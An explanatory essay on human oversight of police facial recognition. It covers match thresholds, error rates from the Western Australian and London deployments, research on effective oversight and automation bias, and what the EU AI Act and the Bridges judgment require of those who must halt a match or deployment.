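# Human oversight of facial recognition and the power to halt a harmful identification in progress

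## How does automated identification work, and where can a person step in?

Facial recognition is a biometric technology that estimates how similar two faces are. In its simplest use, it compares one face with one stored picture, as when a phone unlocks for its owner or a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. Police forces and some shops use it for the harder task of comparing a face with thousands or millions of stored ones, either to find out who someone is or to learn whether they are on a list. An error in such a search can bring the wrong person under suspicion, so police policies commonly require a person to check the result before anyone acts on it. Human oversight includes that check and the wider arrangements by which people authorise, supervise, correct and stop a system. Its effectiveness depends on where in the process a person can step in, how much time they have,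 and what they have the power to stop.

### From a face to a score

The software finds a face in an image, extracts its features as a set of numbers called a template, and compares templates rather than the photographs themselves. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the national guidance for police in England and Wales, notes that each algorithm has its own template format, so a force that changes its software must regenerate all its templates.

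The system compares two templates and produces a similarity score. According to POST, the British Parliament's research office for science and technology, scores run from 0 to 1, and some police forces set their live systems to report a match only at or above a threshold of 0.6. A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that both pictures show the same person. Scores also mean little outside the algorithm that produced them, so a higher threshold on a different algorithm may not give more protection. In 2025 tests of a different police algorithm, also reported by POST, the false-positive figure for Black women reached 9.9% at a threshold of 0.8.

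Police can change the threshold before any faces are scanned, and their choice affects every later review. A lower threshold finds more of the people on the list but also flags more people who are not on it. National Physical Laboratory (2023), a study by Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that London's Metropolitan Police uses and found that false identifications rose when the threshold fell to 0.58 and 0.56, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*. At the settings police use, the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) gives an 89% chance of detecting a person who is on the list, which means the system would miss roughly one listed person in nine. For someone who is not on the list, it gives at worst a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert with a list of 10,000 images. The College of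 Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) nevertheless warns forces against focusing too closely on the detection rate, since false alerts may become too numerous to manage.

### Three ways of searching

Live facial recognition scans the faces of people who pass a camera and, within seconds, compares each one with a watchlist of faces that police have told the system to look for. If a comparison's similarity score is above the threshold, the system produces an alert. The Met's watchlist holds about 17,000 people, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Police normally already know who these people are and want to find them.

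In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator searches a database for a match to a picture of an unidentified person, perhaps taken from a security camera or video doorbell. Britain's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, and police run more than 25,000 such searches a month. Each search produces a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces. If the software simply returns the nearest faces, a stranger who looks similar can top the list when the right person is not in the database.

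In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer in the street photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name, then runs the search from a phone while the person is present. South Wales and Gwent police use it, and the Met is trialling it. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* reports that 125 officers in one pilot area of Merseyside had it on their phones.

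The important difference for oversight is who decides to search. When searching with a phone or a database, an officer chooses a particular image and could decide not to search it. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* leaves phone searches out of its guidance on live systems for this reason. A live system searches every face it detects, so an officer cannot exempt one passer-by. The Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) states that people who walk through the zone cannot opt out.

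### One face, from the camera to the arrest

On 8 July 2026 a live facial recognition system in central Perth detected a 78-year-old man who had failed to appear in court in relation to child sex offences. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported that police charged him with breaching bail. The case came from a five-month trial, and the rules the police published for it show how a face like his is processed.

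People make the first decisions before the van is parked. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, an officer ranked superintendent or above must consider whether the deployment is necessary and proportionate, why it should take place there, and which categories of people belong on the watchlist. The force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) allows this officer to decide not to proceed. Staff then compile the watchlist, where practicable within 24 hours of the start. Anyone who removes an outdated entry or a poor photograph at this point prevents the alerts it could trigger.

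Then the man walks into view. The software automatically captures his face, builds a template, compares it with the list and calculates a score. Nobody can intervene in these steps except by switching the system off. If the score clears the threshold, an alert reaches the operator, who looks at the two images and can dismiss it. If the operator lets it stand, an engagement officer near the camera makes a separate assessment and decides whether to approach. The Western Australian rules require both of them to confirm the alert before any action. They have little time because the man keeps walking while they look.

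An officer who approaches a flagged person is already intervening, but has another chance to correct a mistake by asking for a name and letting the person go. Reuters watched a deployment in Victoria, central London, where an alert reached the control van within an hour. Officers stopped a man, questioned him briefly and released him.

The Western Australia Police Force states that an alert is not by itself a ground for arrest or for using any police power, and British officers must form reasonable grounds of their own. In the Perth case, police arrested the man because he had missed a court date, and the software only located him. Custody staff, prosecutors and judges can still correct a mistake after an arrest, but by then the person has lost some liberty.

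A retrospective search spreads comparable decisions over days. A trained operator compares the candidates with the original picture, and an investigating officer reviews the operator's choice and weighs it with the other evidence. That officer needs corroboration, meaning evidence obtained independently of the match. The reviewers can take their time because nobody is about to walk away, but they cannot settle the question by asking the person, who is not in front of them.

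### What an error rate tells the reviewer

The Western Australia Police Force had scanned 1,380,882 faces by the time the Western Australian trial ended on 31 October 2026. It received 292 alerts and counted 9 of them as incorrect. The force puts the error rate at 0.00065%, which is the share of all faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the error rate is 3.1%, or about one in 32. Qazinform gave the figures after three months as 905,117 faces, 209 alerts and 8 errors, so errors made up 0.0009% of faces and 3.8% of alerts.

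Both percentages are right. The smaller one is relevant to a passer-by who wonders how likely the system is to flag the wrong person. An officer with an alert on the screen needs the larger one, the share of alerts that are wrong, because the software has already set aside more than 1.38 million faces that raised no alert.

Simple arithmetic connects the two rates. Suppose that *N* people pass the camera and *w* of them are on the watchlist. Let *f* be the number of false alerts per person passing, and *t* the share of listed people whom the system detects. Then:

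share of alerts that are wrong = *N f* / (*N f* + *w t*)

With the Home Office's test figures (*f* = 1/6,000 and *t* = 0.89), a crowd of 10,000 produces 1.7 false alerts on average. If ten listed people are in that crowd, the system will also produce about nine correct alerts, and 16% of all alerts will be wrong. If only one listed person is there, the share rises to 65%, even though the software and threshold are the same.

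Real deployments differ even more widely. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, also counted one false match and no arrests directly from the system after more than 500,000 faces. The rail figure from June is about the same per face as the Met's.

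| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | Incorrect | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

One alert is too few to estimate anything from. In an older and more informative case, the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,554 of 2,632 alerts (97%) were wrong.

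Official guidance also measures errors as a share of the faces scanned. The College of Policing advises that false alerts should not exceed 0.1% of the people who pass the camera. In the Western Australian crowd, a system that only just met this standard would have produced about 1,380 false alerts and 283 correct ones. The force could have reported that it complied even though five in six alerts were wrong.

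A reviewer who sees about thirty correct alerts for every wrong one has little reason to doubt the next. This can encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little independent scrutiny, which the Western Australia Police Force lists among the things to watch for after each deployment. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reported police commissioner Col Blanch's statement that none of the nine errors led to an arrest, but that officers questioned the person each time. This gives some cause for concern, because on his account the check by two people stopped none of the errors before an officer spoke to the person. The force might reply that it treats the conversation as part of verifying an alert. In London, officers briefly stopped six of the ten people the system had wrongly flagged, according to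 Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia rejects the police figure and argues that nobody will know the error rate until the courts have dealt with the 122 people arrested. This seems to confuse correct identification with guilt, since a court may acquit someone whom the cameras identified correctly. Better reasons for caution are that the force counted the incorrect alerts itself and that it counted only nine, which, allowing for chance, is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere between about 1.4% and 5.8% of alerts. Neither percentage covers missed alerts, which police can measure only by putting people on a test watchlist and sending them past the cameras.

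### Stopping a match, a deployment or a system

An officer who dismisses an alert stops action on that match, but the cameras keep scanning. An officer on the street has seconds or minutes to decide, while a detective reviewing a candidate list may have days.

Stopping a deployment means switching off the live search at one place, and the order has to arrive while the search is still running, which leaves minutes to hours. The Western Australian rules call for an immediate halt if operators notice degraded performance or an anomaly. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* records that on 12 December 2025 the cameras in the city centre ran from 10:45 to 16:30, scanned 40,766 faces and produced 15 alerts, about one every 23 minutes. Other deployments in the register lasted roughly two to six hours.

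Withdrawing a whole system takes weeks to years and usually involves chief officers, regulators, courts or legislators. Essex Police, for example, paused its live deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a statement by the ICO, the British data protection regulator.

These powers cannot replace one another, partly because they depend on different evidence. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Either way, an operator who handled one of those alerts could not have seen the pattern, which becomes visible only when someone adds up the results of many deployments. The remedy would then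 be to change the threshold or withdraw the software, but neither step would have helped the person an officer was questioning at the time.

### When the match is correct

In February 2024 the Met's system wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a community worker who later joined a legal challenge against the force. This kind of harm starts with a false match, and comparing the two pictures more carefully might prevent it.

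Other harms begin with a correct match. During the trial, Western Australian officers identified and engaged 146 registered sex offenders, equal to half of all alerts and more than the number of arrests. The man Reuters saw in Victoria had triggered an alert because of court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. Such stops may well be justified, and police have caught people breaching their conditions this way. But whether police should stop a particular person for that reason, in that place, is a question of law and proportionality, so a reviewer who only compares faces, even perfectly, would confirm the match and let the stop go ahead.

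In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal in London found that South Wales Police had not fully complied with privacy, data protection and equality law in two pilots of live facial recognition. The case did not depend on a mistaken identification. The judges objected, among other things, that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Police make both decisions before the system issues any alert, so the people who compile the list and authorise the deployment are best placed to prevent this kind of harm.

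## What makes human oversight real rather than nominal?

A police force can have someone at every point where a person could intervene and still lack effective oversight. EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a person to a decision process does not by itself produce better outcomes. An organisation also should not use that person to deflect accountability for what the system does. Researchers in psychology, law, philosophy and computer science have tried to identify what else effective oversight requires.

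### Four conditions for the person at the screen

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can do that reliably only if some available action would avert the harm (causal power), they know about both the harm and the action (epistemic access), they can carry the action out (self-control), and they want to (fitting intentions). On this account, oversight is effective if and only if all four conditions are present to a degree that suits the setting.

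Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options" as causal power, because they only seem to make a difference. Examples include a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the person's decisions by default. When the operator of a live system dismisses an alert, her decision changes nothing if an officer in the street has already received the alert by phone and approaches regardless. An unattractive option can still be real. Switching off the cameras over one doubtful alert, for example, would work, even though the force might lose a day's deployment.

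An operator has epistemic access when she knows enough about the situation, even if she doesn't know everything. She needs to see the camera image and the watchlist photograph at a size she can compare. It also helps to know how old the photograph is, why the person is on the list and what the officers will do if she confirms the match. She doesn't need to know how the algorithm builds its templates, but she will misread the score beside the faces if she takes it for a probability.

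Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Live facial recognition can be similarly uneventful. In the Manchester deployment of December 2025, an alert came about every 23 minutes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring. An alert calls the operator back to the screen, but she then has only seconds to give it her full attention.

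An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests. A malicious overseer would fail this condition, but conflicting roles are probably a more common threat. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and correct unfairness in the software's ranking. An operator whose team is judged by its arrests has a similar conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the overseer's job, concedes that designers may not be able to keep out people with bad intentions, but suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

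Sterz and colleagues argue that someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. So a police force cannot fairly blame an operator for a wrongful stop that she could not have recognised or prevented. People seem to sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight in which a drone crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings concern feelings rather than performance, but an operator who thinks her decisions make no difference has less reason to look closely.

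### Skill and willingness to refuse

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat finding inaccurate and unfair outputs as a signal detection problem. Overseers look for cues that something is wrong and act once they have enough evidence. Gaube and colleagues add that the cues must be available and that the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly.

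Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell a signal from noise from how much evidence they demand before reporting one. For a facial recognition reviewer, the signal is a false match. Let *H* be the share of false alerts that she dismisses and *F* the share of correct alerts that she dismisses by mistake. In the standard model her skill is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who cannot tell the two kinds of alert apart has a *d′* of zero.

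Suppose that a reviewer has a *d′* of 1.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, and faces the 292 alerts of the Western Australian trial, 9 of them incorrect. Her results then depend on how ready she is to dismiss an alert:

| Readiness to dismiss | False alerts dismissed, of 9 | Correct alerts dismissed, of 283 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 64 |
| Moderate | 4 | 14 |
| Low | 2 | 3 |

Her skill, measured by *d′*, is the same in every row. A sharper photograph or more time would raise *d′* and let her catch more false alerts without rejecting more correct ones. Pressure from a supervisor who wants more stops moves her down the table without changing her skill, and training in face comparison would not remove that pressure.

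Under this model, if the force only wanted as few mistakes as possible, this reviewer should accept nearly every alert, because 283 of the 292 are right. The high readiness in the top row makes sense only if wrongly stopping a stranger counts about 31 times as heavily as letting a listed person walk on. That weighting is a value judgement, and if senior officers do not make it openly, the operator or her supervisor will make it instead.

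### Automation bias

Automation bias can make a reviewer reluctant to dismiss alerts, even without pressure from a supervisor. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that this bias is an old problem, well documented in aviation.

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when an operator confirms a false match because the system flagged it. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. An officer near the cameras may stop looking out for a wanted man from the morning briefing, assuming the system will catch him, although it misses some of the people on its list. A detective working through a candidate list can make the same kind of error by failing to consider that the right person may not be in the database.

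Accepting most alerts is not in itself a sign of bias if most of them are correct. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system works reliably. The danger is that people stop checking after a long run without bad consequences, which psychologists call learned carelessness, and so miss the rare error.

Laux and Ruschemeier attribute the bias to interacting technical, psychological, social and normative factors, so telling operators about it is unlikely to be enough. Sterz and colleagues discuss a more promising remedy, which is to have people form their own view before they see the system's result. A live operator cannot do this fully, because the alert brings the face to her attention. A police force could still hide the score until she has compared the two pictures, and keep her verdict from the second reviewer. It should also watch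 for the opposite mistake, "algorithm aversion", which Laux (2023) describes in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* as people preferring human predictions even when the algorithm is more accurate.

### Control beyond the screen

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons and applies to the whole arrangement of people and machines. In one philosophical account, it has two requirements, tracking and tracing.

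Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would behave differently if they changed. Facial recognition software by itself responds only to resemblance. If a court cancelled a man's warrant this morning, the software would still flag him this afternoon. The software and the staff who run it can together respond to the court's decision if staff take his name off the watchlist in time. Compiling the list shortly before each deployment makes it less likely that a cancelled warrant will be missed, but it could still happen.

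Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. This person need not be at the screen. The requirement is not met if the people who understand the system are not the ones who accept responsibility for it. For example, a supplier's engineers may know how the software handles poor photographs but regard its use as police business, while the superintendent who authorises the deployment accepts responsibility but overestimates what the software can do. Even a police force with full control of a system could use it unjustly.

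Laux asks how institutions should plan for overseers who lack competence or have bad incentives. His answer, "institutionalised distrust", borrows from democracies, which earn trust partly by building in safeguards against the people who hold power. He proposes six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. These principles can conflict. For example, rotating a system's auditors makes them harder to capture but gives them less time to learn how the system works.

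The principle of collective decisions supports having two people confirm a match, as the EU's AI Act requires for some biometric systems. Laux reads the rule as a guard against bad incentives, much as a jury guards against one corrupt juror. If two reviewers each let through half of all false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only a quarter will get past both. The gain shrinks if they look at the same blurred photograph or if the second knows the first said yes. This may partly explain why the two-person check in Western Australia did not prevent the mistaken stops.

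### An operator with a stop button

Suppose an operator in a police van has a working stop button. When an alert arrives, her screen shows the face from the camera and the name of the supposed match, but no watchlist photograph. The officers outside receive the alert at the same time and reach the person before she can respond. Her supervisor expects a certain number of police stops per shift.

The operator has causal power over the deployment, because the button turns off the cameras, but not over the imminent stop, because officers are already acting on the alert. She lacks epistemic access because she has no second image to compare, so her *d′* is close to zero. She may have self-control, as she is awake, attentive and free to press the button. She may also start the job with good intentions, but her supervisor's expectation gives her a reason to let doubtful alerts stand. Gaube and colleagues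 warn that productivity targets can have the same effect when they reward rapid acceptance of a system's outputs.

The tracking condition also fails, because officers would stop an innocent lookalike just as they would the wanted person. The supervisor might satisfy the tracing condition by understanding the system and accepting responsibility for it, but that would only help decide whom to blame.

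Fixing only one of these faults does little. If the operator had the watchlist photograph but no extra time, she would recognise some false matches just as the officers reached the person. Extra time would be of little use without the photograph, because she would have nothing to compare the face with. She needs both, and the officers have to wait for her answer. Even then, the supervisor's target would still discourage her from rejecting a match.

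### Can anyone test whether oversight works?

An auditor using a checklist might approve this van. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) sketch what the checklist could include: the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust AI, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. The imagined operator could meet all three requirements. Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat, but they record which measures an organisation has taken, not whether false matches get through. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

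Researchers can test human oversight with an experiment instead of a checklist. Overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they spot bad outputs, override them correctly and step in when necessary. Researchers can also compare different screens, instructions or working conditions. This yields evidence about performance, but it takes expertise and often several studies, and the results may not apply in another setting. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests when software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment where a checklist leaves the answer unclear.

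Ben Green, a researcher and critic of oversight policies, proposes a stricter rule that public bodies should justify using an algorithm by producing evidence that the proposed oversight works. Laux sees much merit in this proposal. For facial recognition, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Samadi and colleagues also call for experiments with human reviewers in *A Human in the Loop is Not Enough*, but acknowledge that these raise technical and ethical difficulties.

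Face matching is easier to test than many other uses of AI because a tester can know in advance whether two photographs show the same person. By contrast, Langer and colleagues observe that fairness has several definitions which no system can satisfy at once, so testers may not agree on the right answer. A matching test would not assess whether a correct match justifies a stop, which is a matter of judgement.

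The main obstacle is that false matches are rare in ordinary use. Measuring the share that reviewers catch to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 60 to 100 false matches, and the Western Australian trial produced nine in five months. A classroom test can supply that many in an afternoon, but reviewers who expect errors will look harder for them. Planting false alerts in real shifts would be more realistic, provided that a safeguard cancels each one before an officer approaches anybody. This seems worth the expense for a system that scans hundreds of thousands of people, and a force could begin with some cheaper questions:

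- Can the reviewer see both images clearly, along with the age of the watchlist photograph and the reason for the listing?
- Can she judge the match in the time she has, and does she catch false matches that a tester has planted?
- If she refuses a match, do the officers actually hold back?
- Can she stop the whole deployment without asking permission, and has anyone timed how long it takes for the cameras and the officers to stand down?
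- Is refusing free of penalty, with no quota for stops and no report that she must write only when she says no?

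## What does the law require of overseers, and when must a use stop?

The law can require that someone be able to stop a system, for example by demanding a stop button and an operator with authority to press it. An organisation could meet this duty in full without ever stopping the system. The law can also require someone to stop using the system in particular circumstances, such as when a judge refuses permission.

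The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets stricter rules for riskier systems, contains both kinds. It divides most duties between the provider, which develops or supplies a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A police force that buys facial recognition software is a deployer.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 is mainly about design. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as consolidated in July 2026, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be in a position to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

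- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

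The phrase "safe state" suits machinery better than surveillance. A stopped robot arm is usually safe, but the stop button in the imagined police van turned off the cameras without recalling the officers. A careful provider would make the button cancel outstanding alerts too, although Article 14 does not explicitly require this.

The list in Article 14(4) covers two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions fairly well. An overseer who understands the system and its output has much of the epistemic access she needs, and the powers to override and interrupt give her causal power. The list offers little more for self-control than awareness of automation bias, and it includes nothing about her intentions. The supervisor's target for stops in the same example would not obviously breach any item. Article 14(4) also does not specify when the operator should press the stop button.

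### Two people must confirm, with an exception

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. Both live and retrospective facial recognition fall under this definition.

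This rule comes closest of any in the Act to an automatic halt on a single match, because no one may act on the match until both reviewers confirm it. The word "separately" also seems to rule out a second reviewer who just signs off on the first one's verdict.

The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for border control, migration, asylum or law enforcement "where Union or national law considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". Only EU or national law can make this exception, so a police chief cannot waive the rule because a second reviewer is inconvenient. But Article 14 contains no test of what is disproportionate, so a national parliament could perhaps exempt live searches in general on the ground that a second check takes too long.

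If national law exempted the police, who can make an arrest, from Article 14's two-person verification rule, the rule would still bind a shop or a stadium, whose staff might eject someone. The exception is defensible for a remote border post with a single trained officer on the night shift, but much harder to defend for a retrospective search, where the reviewers may have days. An exempt police force would still have to comply with the rest of Article 14.

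### When a deployer must suspend a system

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. For a live deployment, authority may be the hardest of these requirements to meet. An operator who must radio a superintendent before switching off the cameras arguably lacks that authority, even if she has a working off button.

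Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if the deployer has reason to consider that it may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must also inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules on AI products. The Act takes its concept of risk from EU product law, where it means potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. The Act applies this concept to fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

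A single false match would probably not meet that standard, since every facial recognition system produces some, but a pattern of them might. If a police force in the EU found a racial imbalance like the one in the Met's false alerts, it would have to ask whether this gave it reason to suspend use. It could decline to suspend by arguing, as the Met did, that the sample was too small. The test seems less demanding than statistical proof, since it requires only "reason to consider" that there may be a risk. But the deployer makes the first judgement about its own system, and a force that never records whom it wrongly flags may never find such a reason.

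Deployers must also report serious incidents immediately. Under the Act, these include incidents that lead to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, so a wrongful arrest after a false match could qualify. Police may leave sensitive operational data out of the report, and reporting does not by itself oblige them to suspend the system.

### Searches after the event

Article 26(10) regulates retrospective searches for a particular person suspected or convicted of an offence. The police need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They must request it in advance, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must immediately stop the use it covered and delete the personal data linked to that use.

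The authorisation requirement has a large exception for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This probably covers the most familiar kind of search, in which a detective tries to name an unknown thief from a shop camera image. Authorisation matters more when the police already know who they are looking for and hope to trace him through weeks of stored footage. So the searches in which a lookalike can most easily become a suspect may have no outside check.

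Even when they do not need authorisation, police may not run untargeted searches that have no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a specific missing person. They also may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

The word "solely" is open to interpretation. An officer might look at the top face on a candidate list, agree that it resembles the suspect and make an arrest. The force could then say that it relied on human judgement as well as the software. But the officer has only given a second opinion on the same pictures, and the force still has no corroboration. Interpreting the rule to allow this arrest would remove most of its value.

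### Live use by police in public places

For live facial recognition, the Act starts from a prohibition. Under Article 5, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing people
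- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
- locating or identifying a suspect in order to investigate, prosecute or punish an offence that appears in Annex II of the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are specifically targeting. They also need a national law that permits the use. A member state may allow all, some or none of these purposes.

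These rules would exclude much British practice. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 who had breached civil orders or notification requirements. Being on the register does not make someone a suspect in a new offence, so it is hard to see which permitted purpose would cover most of those stops. A general watchlist of 17,000 people would also fit poorly with a rule about specifically targeted individuals.

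The police cannot escape the prohibition by holding the footage for a few minutes, because the Act's definition of "real-time" includes limited short delays. The definition does not set how many minutes must pass before a search counts as retrospective. The Act's recitals, which explain its purposes, preserve the power of police to use operator-initiated facial recognition without prior authorisation to identify someone who refuses or is unable to give a name during an identity check. A shop that scans customers for its own purposes falls outside this prohibition because it is not engaged in law enforcement, but EU data protection law still restricts its use of their biometric data.

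Before each use, the police must give their reasons and get authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The court or authority may agree only if it is satisfied, from objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and that its duration, area and the people concerned are limited to what is strictly necessary. In Western Australia, by contrast, a police superintendent makes these decisions.

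In a justified emergency, the police may start using facial recognition before they have authorisation, but they must request it without undue delay, at the latest within 24 hours. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* limits this to situations where obtaining authorisation beforehand is effectively and objectively impossible. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and discard and delete all data, results and outputs of that use.

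This is the clearest duty to stop in the Act, since a refusal leaves the operator and her superiors no discretion, but the refusal can still come too late. Suppose a child is missing and police switch on cameras at a railway station at noon. They have until noon the next day, at the latest, to make their request, and Article 5 sets no deadline for the answer. If the deployment lasted only a few hours, like those in Greater Manchester, the cameras could be off long before a refusal arrived. Deletion would stop the police from keeping or reusing the results, but it could not help a passer-by whom officers had wrongly stopped that afternoon.

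### Which EU duties apply now

The Article 5 rules on live police use have applied since 2 February 2025. Articles 14 and 26 were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The amended *Article 113* postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2). Those sections include Article 14 (Section 2) and Article 26 (Section 3). The postponement covers remote biometric identification because it is high-risk through Article 6(2) and Annex III. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same date for Annex III systems.

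| Provision | What it requires | Kind of duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(3) | Stop live police use and delete the data if the authority refuses authorisation | To stop | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 14(4) | Enable overseers to override the output and interrupt the system | To make stopping possible | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14(5) | Take no action until two people confirm the match, unless the exception applies | To hold back | 2 December 2027 |
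| Article 26(5) | Suspend a system that may present a risk | To stop | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(10) | Stop a retrospective use and delete the data if the authority refuses authorisation | To stop | 2 December 2027 |

The AI Act currently requires police to end a live use of facial recognition when an authority refuses to authorise it, but does not yet require anyone to give the operator a working stop button. Article 5 also requires police to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment "as provided for in Article 27", which is among the postponed provisions. Because the duty to complete the assessment is in Article 5, a force would be unwise to treat the delay as an exemption.

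The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation also weakened a duty already in force. Organisations that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, meaning that they knew enough to make informed decisions about AI. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The change is modest, but until December 2027 the Act has no stronger rule on the competence of the people who review matches.

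### What *Bridges* decided about the human check

The AI Act does not govern British police operations, and the UK has no statute specifically about police facial recognition. Forces use the technology under their general powers, within the limits of human rights, data protection and equality law. *Bridges* remains the leading judgment on how those limits apply. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over two deployments in Cardiff, the first while he was shopping in December 2017 and the second at a protest in March 2018. He was not on the watchlist and no officer stopped him.

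The Court of Appeal's decision on equality matters most for human oversight. Under the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. South Wales Police had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias. In its defence, the force could say that an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it, and the lower court had given weight to that safeguard.

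The Court of Appeal held that a human check at the end of the process did not by itself satisfy the equality duty. People also make mistakes, particularly when they identify others. In any case, the duty concerns what an authority investigates and considers before it acts, so a later check cannot replace that inquiry.

This reasoning also seems right for a practical reason. A reviewer who rejects most false matches still cannot see a pattern across many deployments, and if the software wrongly flags one group more often, more of the mistakes she misses will affect that group.

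The judges objected that the force did not know whether the software was biased; they did not find that it was. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The court thought this understandable, but said it did not excuse the force from its own duty. When a supplier withholds such details, a police force therefore has to obtain evidence about bias in some other way, such as independent testing.

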